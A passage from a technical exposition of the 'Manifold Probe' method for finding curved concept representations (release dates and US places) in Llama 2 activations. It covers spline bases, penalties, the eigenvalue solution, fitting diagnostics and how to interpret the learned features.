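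Gurnee and Tegmark also held out entire decades and entire types of work. They measured the proximity error, the share of entities whose predictions lie closer to the true value than the prediction for the entity in question (0.5 is chance). For Llama-2-7b and the dates of works, holding out a decade raised the error only from 0.147 to 0.158, but holding out a type raised it from 0.224 to 0.305. The predictions for the unseen type stayed in roughly the right order, which suggests an offset between types and is another reason to fit songs, films and books separately. This form of the decade test doesn't work for the Manifold Probe, because if the training set contains nothing from the 1970s, only the roughness penalty determines f there.

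### A basis for the features

Each candidate feature is a weighted sum of known functions, f(z) = β₁h₁(z) + … + β_m h_m(z), so fitting f means finding the m coefficients. For a concept on a line, Modell uses cubic B-splines, which divide the range of z at points called knots. Between neighbouring knots f is a cubic polynomial, and the pieces join so that value, slope and curvature match. Each basis function is non-zero on at most four neighbouring intervals, so changing one coefficient changes f only there. Modell makes the basis far more flexible than necessary, with 280 knots for seventy years of release dates, and relies on the penalty to smooth f. Using too few knots is riskier, because adjusting the penalty cannot produce a bend that the basis cannot express.

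A tensor product basis for latitude and longitude contains every product of a latitude spline and a longitude spline. The number of functions grows quickly, since 40 latitude splines and 80 longitude splines give 3,200 products.

Cyclic concepts need a periodic basis, such as splines that wrap around or the sines and cosines of whole multiples of the angle. An ordinary spline on the day of the year lets f jump between 31 December and 1 January. It can still be useful as a test, because if the two ends of the fitted manifold meet anyway, the loop comes from the activations and not from the basis.

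### The two penalties

On a training set, the probe minimises

Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − wᵀxᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f J(f), with J(f) = ∫ f″(z)² dz,

subject to the same constraints as in the population, now applied to sample averages. J is the integrated squared second derivative, a standard measure of roughness. On a circle, cos kθ has a roughness proportional to k⁴, so the third harmonic costs 81 times as much as the first. The size of J also depends on units, and measuring time in decades instead of years multiplies it by 1,000. For surfaces, the usual version adds up the squared second derivatives in both coordinates and twice the squared mixed derivative. In raw degrees this smooths unevenly, since at 45° north a degree of longitude covers 79 km and a degree of latitude 111 km.

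A straight line has no roughness, so as λ_f grows, the first feature approaches the year itself and the first fit approaches an ordinary ridge regression for the year. A straight first feature is therefore evidence about the network only if it stays straight when λ_f is smaller.

The ridge penalty λ_w‖w‖² restrains the readout. Emneby and colleagues work out its effect on each principal component of the activations. If the component has variance σ² and covariance c with the target, its weight is

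c / (σ² + λ_w/n).

In a finite sample, even an irrelevant component has a small chance covariance with the target. Without the penalty, dividing that covariance by a tiny variance produces a large weight. With 8,000 inputs and λ_w = 10⁴, the value selected for birth years, λ_w/n is 1.25. A component with variance 0.02 then keeps under 2% of its unpenalised weight, while one with variance 4 keeps about three quarters. With the target scaled to variance 1 and 80% of the inputs used for training, the unpenalised probe had a squared error of 0.05 in training and 0.38 on held-out inputs, so R² fell from about 0.95 to 0.62. The ridge probe had errors of 0.27 and 0.28, respectively.

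As λ_w becomes very large, the variances in the denominator become negligible compared with it, and w becomes proportional to the covariance between activation and feature, which is the encoding direction u. The penalty thus moves the readout from C⁻¹u towards u.

### The closed form

For fixed penalties, Modell's Proposition 4 reduces the whole search to one eigenvalue problem. It uses the following matrices.

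| Matrix | Size | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| X | n × p | activations, one per row, minus their mean |
| H | n × m | basis functions evaluated at each zᵢ, minus their means |
| S | m × m | roughness: βᵀSβ = J(f) |
| Σ = HᵀH/n | m × m | βᵀΣβ is the variance of f in the sample |
| A = X(XᵀX + λ_w I)⁻¹Xᵀ | n × n | turns a target into its ridge predictions |
| M = Hᵀ(I − A)H + λ_f S | m × m | βᵀMβ is the lowest penalised error for f |

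Let y = Hβ be the values of a candidate feature on the training inputs. The best readout is w = (XᵀX + λ_w I)⁻¹Xᵀy, and its predictions are Xw = Ay. Expanding the square gives

‖y − Xw‖² + λ_w‖w‖² = yᵀy − 2yᵀXw + wᵀ(XᵀX + λ_w I)w.

The last term equals wᵀXᵀy by the formula for w, so the total is yᵀy − yᵀXw = yᵀ(I − A)y. Adding the roughness gives βᵀMβ.

What remains is to minimise βᵀMβ subject to βᵀΣβ = 1. Setting the gradient of βᵀMβ − ν(βᵀΣβ − 1) to zero gives the generalised eigenvalue problem

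Mβ = νΣβ.

Multiplying by βᵀ from the left shows that ν = βᵀMβ, so each eigenvalue is the penalised error of its feature. The first feature has the smallest eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues satisfy β_jᵀΣβ_k = 0, so their features are uncorrelated. The second smallest eigenvalue therefore gives the second feature, and so on.

Without penalties, ν is just the residual sum of squares. The feature has variance 1, so its total sum of squares is n, and

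ν = n(1 − R²).

For the ellipse from the previous section, with basis functions √2 cos z and √2 sin z and n = 1,000, Σ is close to the identity matrix in a typical sample, and M is close to a diagonal matrix with entries 500 and 200. The eigenvalue 200 corresponds to the sine and gives R² = 0.8, and the eigenvalue 500 corresponds to the cosine and gives R² = 0.5. With penalties, ν also includes the penalty terms, so 1 − ν/n is only a lower bound on the training R².

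Without a penalty, new code is simple to check against any standard routine for canonical correlations. The squared canonical correlations are the eigenvalues of (HᵀH)⁻¹HᵀX(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀH in the notation used here (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2024, *Canonical Correlation Analysis*). These eigenvalues must equal 1 − ν/n, so the routine should return the square roots of 1 − ν/n.

For each feature, the remaining parts of the probe are

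w = (XᵀX + λ_w I)⁻¹XᵀHβ, b = −wᵀx̄, u = XᵀHβ/n,

where x̄ is the mean activation. Because H contains centred basis functions, f at a new value has to be βᵀ(h(z) − h̄), with h̄ the training mean of the basis. Modell writes βᵀh(z), which agrees only if βᵀh̄ = 0, and the eigenvalue problem does not enforce that. It is also best never to build A, which for 15,000 inputs has 225 million entries. M needs only HᵀAH, and this follows from the much smaller matrices XᵀX and XᵀH.

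### Alternating between two regressions

One eigenvalue problem uses the same two penalties for every feature. Modell prefers to set them separately for each feature, and so recommends alternating least squares, which repeats two regressions:

1. With f fixed, regress its values Hβ on the activations with a ridge penalty. This gives w.
2. With w fixed, regress the predictions Xw on the basis functions with the roughness penalty, keeping f uncorrelated with earlier features. Rescale the result to variance 1. This gives a new f.

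For the first feature, both steps together replace β by Tβ, up to scale, where

T = (HᵀH + λ̃_f S)⁻¹HᵀAH

and λ̃_f is the roughness penalty in step 2. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by the same matrix and rescaling it is power iteration. If we write the starting vector as a combination of eigenvectors of T, each round multiplies every component by its eigenvalue, and the component with the largest eigenvalue eventually dominates.

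To see that this is the right eigenvector, rearrange Mβ = νΣβ into

HᵀAHβ = [(1 − ν/n)HᵀH + λ_f S]β.

If λ̃_f = λ_f/(1 − ν/n), the bracket equals (1 − ν/n)(HᵀH + λ̃_f S), and so Tβ = (1 − ν/n)β. The smallest ν corresponds to the largest eigenvalue of T. Modell's proof shows only that β is an eigenvector, but its eigenvalue must also be the largest. If T had an eigenvector γ with a larger eigenvalue, substituting γ into the objective would give γᵀMγ < νγᵀΣγ, and ν would not be the minimum. The two roughness penalties differ because step 2 fits a shrunken feature and rescales it afterwards. At ν/n = 0.5, for example, λ̃_f has to be twice λ_f.

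With fixed penalties, the iteration converges if the largest eigenvalue of T is distinct and the starting vector has some component along its eigenvector, which a random start almost surely has. Each round shrinks the error by the ratio of the second eigenvalue to the first. For eigenvalues of 0.8 and 0.5, thirty rounds reduce it a millionfold. For 0.50 and 0.49, the same reduction takes almost 700 rounds. Stopping early then does little harm if the researcher keeps both features, because the pair spans nearly the same functions as it would at convergence. The same iteration finds later features when restricted to functions uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

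Several formulas in the paper contain mistakes that matter to anyone writing code from them. A is correct in the statement of Proposition 4 but not in its proof.

| Item | As printed | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| A in the proof of Proposition 4 | Xᵀ(XᵀX + λ_w I)Xᵀ | X(XᵀX + λ_w I)⁻¹Xᵀ |
| Eigenvalues of the d features, smallest first | ν_m, …, ν_{m−d}, which is d + 1 values | ν_m, …, ν_{m−d+1} |
| Roughness term when rearranging Mβ = νΣβ | λ̃_f S | λ_f S |
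| Gap condition for convergence | ν_k > ν_{k+1}, which concerns the largest ν | a gap above each of the d smallest ν |
| Starting condition | on the initial w | on the initial β, the algorithm's actual input |

### Setting the penalties from the data

Each step of the alternation is an ordinary penalised regression, so standard criteria can choose its penalty. Generalised cross-validation (GCV) picks the λ that minimises

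n‖y − ŷ‖² / (n − τ)²,

where ŷ are the fitted values and τ is the effective number of parameters. For the ridge step, τ is the sum of d_j²/(d_j² + λ) over the singular values d_j of X, and it falls from p towards zero as λ grows. With n = 1,000, a fit that leaves a residual sum of 300 with τ = 100 scores 0.37. A fit that lowers the residual to 280 with τ = 200 scores 0.44 and loses. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) instead treats the penalised coefficients as random draws from a normal distribution whose variance depends on λ, averages over them, and picks the λ under which the observed y is most probable. Modell used REML for the results on Llama 2.

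Both criteria take little compute. After one singular value decomposition of X and one of H, solving the ridge problem for another λ takes about p operations, and the compute per round no longer depends on n.

However, the criteria treat y as given, although it was fitted in the previous round to be easy to predict from the same activations, so λ_w can come out too small. They also assume independent inputs, but the 25 prompts for each object are related, so cross-validation that leaves out whole objects is safer. The iteration is guaranteed to converge only with fixed penalties, so it makes sense to fix both once they settle and then run it to convergence. Emneby and colleagues would choose λ_w by the effect of interventions, because in a small transformer they tested, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out data ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, but intervening with it had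 no effect on the output.

The full procedure looks like this:

```
input: training pairs (x_i, z_i), basis h, roughness matrix S
X = rows x_i - mean(x)
H = rows h(z_i) - mean(h)
change the basis so that S = I, then drop directions where H is zero
Sigma = H'H / n

for k = 1, 2, ...
    beta = random vector with beta' Sigma beta_j = 0 for all j < k
    beta = beta / sqrt(beta' Sigma beta)
    repeat until beta settles
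        y = H beta
        choose lambda_w by GCV or REML for the regression of y on X
        w = inverse(X'X + lambda_w I) X'y
        y = X w
        choose lambda_f by GCV or REML for the regression of y on H
        beta = minimiser of |y - H beta|^2 + lambda_f beta' S beta
               subject to beta' Sigma beta_j = 0 for all j < k
        beta = beta / sqrt(beta' Sigma beta)
    w   = inverse(X'X + lambda_w I) X'H beta
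    b   = -w' mean(x)
    u_k = X'H beta / n
    f_k(z) = beta' (h(z) - mean(h))
    compute R2 of w'x + b as a prediction of f_k on held-out data
    stop once R2 stays below zero
```

The order of operations in the change of basis matters where the data have gaps. For example, some splines on a map of the United States cover only ocean, so the data don't determine their coefficients. If the basis has already been changed so that S is the identity, dropping the undetermined directions picks the smoothest continuation across the gap. Dropping them in the original basis sets these coefficients to zero, so f falls to zero over the water even though no data support this.

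### How much data the probe needs

Modell expects that large models need training sets in the order of tens of thousands of examples. A theoretical result on canonical correlations shows why. Suppose the activations have nothing to do with the concept, and a researcher fits the probe without penalties. Predicting a single fixed target gives an average training R² of about p/n. Searching for the best target gives more. Writing a = p/n and b = m/n, the highest training R² is close to

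(√(a(1 − b)) + √(b(1 − a)))²

when all three numbers are large. For activations with 4,096 entries and 280 basis functions, this comes to the following values.

| Training inputs | R² for one fixed target | R² for the best target |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 8,000 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 15,000 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 50,000 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The true R² is zero in every row. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2023), in *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis*, trace the result for unrelated data to Wachter in 1980 and extend the analysis to data with a real correlation, where the estimated combinations lie on cones around the true ones. The cones narrow only as n grows relative to both p and m, so a shortage of data distorts the shape of a feature as well as its score. Penalties reduce both problems, but the theory for unpenalised fits doesn't predict by how much.

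With too little data, a probe can also miss a representation that exists. In *Before the Choice* (2026), the score of a control probe rose from 0.394 to 0.752 as its training set grew from about 218 examples to 852. Refitting on half of the data is a quick way to check whether test R² is still rising with the amount of data. Repeated prompts about the same value of a concept don't count as new examples of it. The 4,700 activations of Berdnikov and Liokumovich, for instance, cover only 188 positions on the sky.

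### What principal component analysis can discard

For smaller datasets, Modell suggests projecting the activations onto their largest principal components first. With 5,000 inputs, reducing 4,096 dimensions to 100 lowers the spurious R² in the first row from 0.96 to 0.14.

The projection keeps the directions with the most variance, whatever causes it. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the first several components separated the types of entity in their datasets, and that probes needed more than these. In the birth-year experiment, the readout that worked best for interventions had a variance of 3.83 and made little use of the top component, whose variance was 25,570. With the generic prompts about stars, the signal was weak even in the top 32 components.

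Discarding a component can worsen the fit even if the feature has no effect on that component, because the readout may have to use it to cancel noise. In the earlier example of an activation with entries (f + n, n), keeping only the larger of the two principal components lowers R² from 1 to 0.28.

It therefore makes sense to fit the projection on the training set, try several numbers of components, and check whether new features appear as the number grows. The second regression doesn't require the projection, because once the features are known, regressing the full activations on them recovers encoding vectors in all p dimensions.

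### Signs of a bad fit

A high training R² with a test R² near zero means the readout has memorised the training inputs. The remedies are a larger λ_w, fewer components or more data. Test R² has no lower bound, so one very negative score can make an average over several splits or features misleading. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* reports any score below −1 as −1.

Another bad sign is a feature with a narrow spike where the data are sparse. If five works out of 1,000 date from before 1952, a function that is 14 for those five and almost zero for all others has variance 1. A readout with thousands of weights can single out any five works, so the training R² is close to 1. Plotting each feature above a histogram of z makes the problem visible. A larger λ_f usually removes the spike, and trimming the sparse end of the range always does.

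Shuffling the labels tests the whole procedure. The researcher reassigns the concept values at random, repeats every step including the choice of penalties, and computes test R² again, which should now be near zero or negative. If the real result beats all of 20 shuffles, its p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. All rows for the same object should receive the same new label. If the probe still predicts the shuffled labels on test data, the same objects are in both the training and test sets. Shuffling single rows would hide this leak, because it breaks the link between an object's training rows and its test rows.

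An ordinary shuffle can't detect confounding because it destroys the confounder's relation to the year. Shuffling years separately within songs, films and books preserves the relation between type and year. In the earlier example of a network that represents whether a work is a song but nothing about dates, the R² of 0.12 remains after this restricted shuffle, which shows that it is spurious.

Neither kind of shuffle shows whether the network learned anything in training. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two-dimensional points through a network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both coordinates almost perfectly. The natural control is to probe a copy of the model with random weights on the same inputs. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) attributes cases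 where random representations beat trained ones to overfitting, but the information is present in Kutluozen and colleagues' random network. They therefore also measure the share of the activations' total variance that the concept explains. At a width of 1,024 units, this share was 0.99 in a trained network with strong weight decay and about 0.2 in the random one. They warn that a concept on a curved manifold scores low because the measure uses the concept's raw coordinates. The Manifold Probe can avoid this by using the learned features. The share is then the sum of the squared lengths ‖u_k‖² divided by the total variance. It will be small even in a trained language model because activations contain many other concepts, but a researcher can compare it with the share in the untrained copy.

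## Reading the learned features: time and place in Llama 2

Modell applied the Manifold Probe to release dates and places in Llama 2-7b. The results show that the probe's ranked list of features still needs a lot of interpretation.

### The data

The 29,503 songs, films and books in the time data have release dates between 1950 and 2020, written as decimal years. The place data contain the latitude and longitude of 17,381 places in the mainland United States. Gurnee and Tegmark drew both sets largely from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and dropped works whose articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years. Modell's further filtering removed about 6% of their works and 42% of their places.

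For each entry, Modell ran a string such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" or "Lake of the Ozarks" through the model and recorded the last token's activation at each of the 32 layers. The 280 knots for time are three months apart. The 40 knots in latitude are about 0.6° apart, and the 80 in longitude are about 0.7° apart. The splines for time are fine enough to follow the edge of a decade, and those for place are fine enough to follow the border of most states, if the roughness penalty is low enough.

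Creators' names may inflate the test scores, because Modell mentions only a 50–50 split, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark kept all works by one creator on the same side of theirs. Some place names may also reveal the location. In the world dataset from which Gurnee and Tegmark took many of their US places, about a quarter of the names included a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County".

### How many features are real

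At each layer, Modell kept adding features until their test R² stayed below zero. The probe orders features by how well it fits the training data, so a weak feature can score below zero on the test set while the next one scores above zero.

Chance alone cannot raise a test R² far above zero. Suppose a learned feature is unrelated to the activations, and its predictions have variance v on n test inputs. These predictions lower R² by v, while a chance correlation of Z standard deviations raises it by 2Z√(v/n). The net gain is at most Z²/n, reached when v = Z²/n. With 14,751 test works, a chance correlation of three standard deviations therefore raises R² by at most about 0.0006. A feature with a test R² of 0.01 is thus not due to chance, provided that the test inputs are independent.

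The number of features that pass this test is a lower limit on the number of readable features, not the dimension d of the manifold. If a feature is only slightly readable, the estimation error in its readout can outweigh the signal and push the test R² below zero. A larger training set would reveal such a feature, so the count grows with the data, and the individual scores are more informative than the count.

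In both datasets, the scores rise through the first half of the layers and then level off, as they did for Gurnee and Tegmark's direct probes. This fits earlier work they cite showing that early and middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at its last token. For places, three features are considerably more predictable than the rest at every layer.

### Comparison with probes for year, latitude and longitude

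Modell also fitted ordinary ridge probes to the year, the latitude and the longitude. For time, the first learned feature is very close to the year at every layer, and the scores for the feature and the year are nearly equal. The probe that learns the features searches all smooth functions of time, so the year is close to the most readable one. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe for the year had a test R² of 0.788 in Llama 2-7b, 60% of the way through the layers. A nonlinear probe with 256 hidden units did slightly worse, at 0.746.

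For places, the best learned feature has a higher test R² than either latitude or longitude. (Modell writes "time representations" in this comparison, but must mean the representations of places.) This result alone doesn't show that the network represents anything beyond the two coordinates, because the best feature might be a diagonal axis across the map. Suppose latitude and longitude are uncorrelated and scaled to variance 1, each has an R² of 0.80, and the prediction of one has a covariance of 0.05 with the other. A diagonal axis then has an R² of 0.85.

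The three leading features are better evidence. At most two uncorrelated features can be linear functions of latitude and longitude, so at least one of the three must be nonlinear. The sheet that represents the map must therefore curve into a third dimension, and it must curve quite strongly because that feature is also well above the rest.

The gap after the third feature is relevant to a concern Gurnee and Tegmark raised about their own probes. A network might store only which state a place is in, with a separate direction for each state. A latitude probe could then add up these directions, weighted by each state's latitude, and the map would come from the probe's training labels. To test this, they held out one state at a time from training. In Llama 2-7b, the average proximity error rose from 0.144 to 0.192, where 0.5 is chance. The probes placed held-out states in the right direction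 relative to the others but not in the right position.

Separate directions for the states would also give a different list of learned features. If the states were equally common and their directions equally strong and noisy, every contrast between states would have the same R², and no three features would stand out. If the states were unequal, some contrasts would have a higher R², but these would favour the states with the most places in the data. The network must therefore represent some states as more alike than others. It could still do so with yes-or-no features for larger regions, such as the South, and Gurnee and Tegmark's test cannot rule that out either.

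### Varimax rotation

The features that the probe ranks by R² are often hard to name. Rotating them leaves the manifold unchanged, so a researcher can look for a rotation that gives simpler features. Modell used Varimax, a rotation method that psychologists have used since the 1950s to interpret the results of factor analysis.

For features with mean 0 and variance 1, Varimax maximises the sum of their kurtoses. The kurtosis of such a feature is its average fourth power, which is 3 for a normal distribution. Because the average square is fixed at 1, kurtosis is high when a few values are large and the rest are close to zero. Varimax therefore favours features that are nearly zero for most inputs.

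This example has four equally common decades and two features. One feature separates later from earlier decades, and the other separates the first and last decades from the middle two. Rotating both features by 45° gives the last two rows.

| Feature | 1950s | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| f₂ | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| (f₁ + f₂)/√2 | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 2 |
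| (f₁ − f₂)/√2 | −1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 2 |

After rotation by an angle α, the two kurtoses add up to 2 + 2 sin²(2α), which is largest at 45°. At that angle, each feature is zero for two decades and has opposite signs for the other two. Varimax makes the features sparse, but it cannot turn two features into one for each of the four decades.

Rotation also averages the scores. If f₁ has an R² of 0.8 and f₂ has 0.4, each rotated feature has 0.6. In general, the R² of a rotated feature is a weighted average of the original scores, and their sum stays the same. Rotation thus makes the features easier to name but mixes the most readable one with the others.

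Modell rotated the top 5 time features and the top 32 place features from layer 16. The rotated time features are concentrated in different parts of the period, and Modell concludes that the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s are approximately linearly separated. The five rotated time features have test R² values of 0.44, 0.42, 0.39, 0.37 and 0.34, each about half the value for the year. Many of the rotated place features are concentrated in a single state each.

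### Are the decades and states in the network?

Statisticians have long argued over whether rotated factors mean anything. If the factors are normally distributed, every rotation fits the data equally well, so we can't learn how the data arose by choosing the simplest one. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, showed that Varimax recovers the factors, given enough data, if they are independent and have a kurtosis above 3. Any variable that is zero with probability above 5/6 meets the kurtosis condition, which explains why looking for sparse factors worked in practice. Han (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, examines how this result depends on the sample size, the number of factors and their kurtosis.

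This theorem does not support the decades, because the learned features are all functions of the same year and so are not independent. If a feature for the 1970s is high, a feature for the 1990s has to be low. The same is true of features for states. Varimax can still give a convenient description, but we need other evidence that the network itself distinguishes decades or states.

Linear separation is weak evidence in the case of decades, because a curve with a single bend is enough to separate all seven, at least before noise blurs them. If a probe can read both z and z², it can also read 25 − (z − 1975)², which is positive between 1970 and 1980 and negative everywhere else. The same construction works for any other interval, such as 1973 to 1981.

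Even the width of the rotated features may come from the method. Suppose the features are five smooth waves, cos(πkt) for k = 1 to 5, where t runs from 0 in 1950 to 1 in 2020. Combinations of these waves and a constant can form six bumps, each equal to 1 at the centre of one sixth of the period and 0 at the other five centres. The bumps are 70/6 ≈ 11.7 years apart. A cosine has a kurtosis of 1.5, while each bump has at least 2.8, so Varimax should turn the waves into something close to these bumps. It can't reproduce all six exactly, because it rotates only the five waves, without the constant. The result would look much like decades, although the waves contain no decade boundaries.

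Repeating the rotation with a different number of features would help settle this. With eight features, the bumps from smooth waves would be about 70/9 ≈ 7.8 years apart, whereas real decade features should keep their edges at 1970, 1980 and so on. Modell reports the rotation only for five features.

The evidence for states is better. Rotated waves would give patches of roughly similar size wherever the data are equally dense, and these patches wouldn't be expected to follow borders. States differ greatly in size, so smooth patches would be unlikely to match many of them by accident. But Modell judges the match from maps rather than measuring it. One could correlate each rotated feature with membership of its state, then compare the result with that for regions of the same shape shifted a few degrees sideways. Leaving out all place names that contain a state's name would show whether the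 features only reflect that word in the input.

### Distances along the curve

The shape of the curve φ(z), unlike the features, doesn't depend on the mix of dates in the data or on the rotation, so we may learn more about the network from distances along the curve. Modell and colleagues worked out when these distances match distances between concept values.

They assume that representations have length one and that, for nearby values, cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between them. For two nearby values,

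‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d²,

because g(0) = 1. A short step between concept values therefore becomes a step in activation space that is √(−2g′(0)) times as long. Any path consists of many short steps, so its whole length grows by the same factor.

The theorem concerns length along the curve, and straight-line distance behaves quite differently. If the similarity between two years d apart is exp(−d²/800), for example, the length along the curve is d/20. Years 35 apart are then separated by 1.75 along the curve, and years 70 apart by 3.5. The corresponding straight-line distances are 1.25 and 1.41, so doubling the gap in years adds very little.

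Modell and colleagues tested this on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small. They estimated distances along the curve by linking each activation to its nearest neighbours and adding up the lengths of the links. These distances did not match differences in years, because recent years lay farther apart than early ones. They did match differences in log(2019 − year), with a correlation of 0.99, where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the interval from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910.

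The logarithmic scale fits very well, but the researchers chose it after the plain scale had failed, so the fit needs confirmation on other data. Both scales put the years in the same order, so a rank correlation could not have revealed the difference. For dates of the year in OpenAI's text embeddings, unadjusted circular distance gave a correlation of 0.97, although the researchers first had to reduce the embeddings to a few principal components. They warn that a single false link between distant parts of a curve can cause enormous errors.

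The Manifold Probe would avoid that problem, because it gives φ(z) as a formula. The length of the curve between two dates is the integral of ‖u₁f₁′(z) + … + u_d f_d′(z)‖ over the years between them. Comparing this length across decades would show whether Llama 2 also stretches recent years, but Modell doesn't report this comparison. The result would depend somewhat on the fit, since dropping features or smoothing them too much shortens the curve.

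### Curves from word statistics

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the regular decline of similarity with distance to the text on which models train. The paper starts with word embeddings, an older kind of language model that gives each word one fixed vector and learns only from how often words appear near each other. The inner product of the vectors for words i and j approximates log(P_ij/(P_iP_j)), where P_ij is the probability that the two words appear together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities.

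If this quantity depends only on the number of months between two month names, then each row in a table of all twelve months is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are sines and cosines. The principal components of the embeddings are these eigenvectors scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues, so each component is a wave with a whole number of cycles per year. If similarity falls off gradually as months get further apart, the slowest waves are the largest, so the top two components form a circle and the later ones add smaller, faster waves.

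Years work similarly but don't wrap around. Karkada and colleagues solve the case in which the statistic falls off as exp(−|Δ|/σ), where Δ is the gap between two years and σ sets how quickly the similarity fades. The components are again waves of rising frequency, but they no longer complete whole numbers of cycles. A wave with frequency k has amplitude √(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)), so amplitude falls as frequency rises.

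Their theory also explains why direct probes succeed. A linear probe for the year can add up the available waves to approximate a straight line, and each extra wave reduces the error. For the angle θ on a circle, one and two frequencies give the earlier scores of 0.61 and 0.76. The year has no jump like the angle's at ±180°, so the slowest half-wave alone accounts for 98.6% of its variance.

Karkada and colleagues tested both the assumption about language and its consequences. In English Wikipedia, the statistic for pairs of months or years closely follows the gap between them. After estimating the free parameters from the text, they predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves in embeddings of 25,000 words, but typically not their absolute size. They found similar curves for months and for the years from 1700 to 2020 in Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. For the 48 contiguous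 states, a model based only on distances between their centres gave patterns that vary slowly across the map, and embeddings and language models showed similar patterns. In Gemma, they had to leave out the largest component, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the others.

In another experiment, they removed the direct evidence of the months' order by altering the statistics so that no two months appeared together more or less often than chance. The embeddings of the months still formed a circle in the right order. They left out May when computing the components because the word has another meaning. The order remained because many other words are seasonal, such as "ski", which appears near "December" more often than near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but number words such as "one" and "two" were not.

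This result makes it easier to extend the account to Modell's data, in which the inputs are titles rather than years. Song titles from the same year may rarely appear together, but they share a vocabulary of artists, formats and events. If that vocabulary shifts gradually over time, the same mechanism could arrange titles along a curve. No one has tested this for the titles in Llama 2, and the proofs apply to word embeddings, which don't use context as a language model does. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) does report curves and surfaces for ages, temperatures and colours in a later model, Llama 3.1-8B, using sentences that varied mainly in the concept value.

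The account also conflicts with the distance theorem's assumption that similarity is a smooth function of squared distance, because an exponential has a sharp corner at Δ = 0. If cosine similarity were exp(−|Δ|/σ), the squared distance between nearby points would be about 2|Δ|/σ, so the distance itself would grow with the square root of the gap. Twelve monthly steps would then total √12 ≈ 3.5 times the length of one yearly step, and the curve would have no definite length. Measuring the curve with both step sizes would reveal this, but noise in the centroids has a similar effect and would have to be subtracted first. Bhalla and colleagues call the word "manifold" partly convention and partly hope. The exponential shows why some caution is justified, since a spline fitted with a roughness penalty is smooth even if the network's representation isn't.

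### What any gradual change would produce

The first learned time feature is nearly linear, and Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts that the features after it are waves of increasing frequency. Much weaker assumptions are enough to produce this pattern, so it is not necessarily a discovery about how networks represent time.

Suppose each year's representation is the previous year's plus an independent random step of fixed average length, in a space with thousands of dimensions. This random walk contains no information about time except that nearby years are similar. Its principal components are still the half-waves cos(πkt) for k = 1, 2, 3, ..., where t runs from 0 to 1 over the range of years, and the kth component explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component is so close to a straight line that the two would be hard to tell apart in a plot of noisy data.

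We can predict the probe's scores by adding equal noise in all directions. For the following table, we set the noise so that the first score equals the 0.788 that Gurnee and Tegmark found for the year.

| Wave k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the curve's variance | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Predicted R² | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 1.88 |

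The scores of Modell's five rotated features add up to 1.97, and rotation doesn't change the sum. The random walk, with only one fitted number, comes within 5% of this total. The comparison is rough because the two studies used somewhat different data and layers, years are not equally common, and real noise differs between directions. Still, the scores give little reason to think that Llama 2's curve for time has more structure than gradual change would produce.

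The random walk is also a limiting case of Karkada and colleagues' theory. When σ is much longer than the period, exp(−|Δ|/σ) is close to 1 − |Δ|/σ, which gives the same half-waves in the same proportions. The shape of the features therefore can't show that word statistics caused the curve. Their evidence for this comes from the statistics they measured and the experiment with the months.

Not every representation gives this pattern. The features of a closed loop start with a sine and a cosine, and none of them is a slope. Seven separate, equally strong directions for seven equally common decades would give six features with the same R². In Llama 2, the first time feature has an R² of about 0.79 and the next four average only 0.29, so the network does not represent release dates by decade labels alone.

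The order of the waves is weaker evidence than their scores. Each feature has to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, so later features have to cross zero, and the roughness penalty leads to slower waves coming first. Even on pure noise, the probe would tend to return a slope followed by faster waves, but their test R² would be near zero.

Departures from the regular pattern are more informative, because gradual change doesn't explain them. In Karkada and colleagues' embeddings, the curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which are the subject of a great many Wikipedia articles. Waves that speed up towards the present might indicate a stretched time scale like the one in GPT-2 small, but waves also speed up wherever the data are dense, roughly in proportion to the square root of the density. A researcher should therefore give all years equal weight before interpreting the spacing.

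## Fitting one probe or one average to each slice of the concept

The Manifold Probe requires a spline basis, two penalties and an eigenvalue problem. A simpler method is to divide the concept's range into slices, such as single years, and fit one vector to each slice. The vector can be the weights of a classifier for that slice or the average activation within it. The vectors, taken in order of concept value, trace a curve that a researcher can plot directly. Modell lists fitting a classifier to each slice among the few earlier proposals for finding the shape of a manifold in superposition.

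### Linear field probes

An ordinary linear probe turns an activation into one number. Yocum and colleagues consider the possibility that an activation represents a feature field, their term for a function over the concept space. One example is a belief distribution, which gives a probability for every possible value. For the release year of an unfamiliar song, it might put half of the probability near 1970 and half near 1990, which a single year can't represent.

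A linear field probe predicts the field as

f(x, z) = ⟨x, Ψ(z)⟩,

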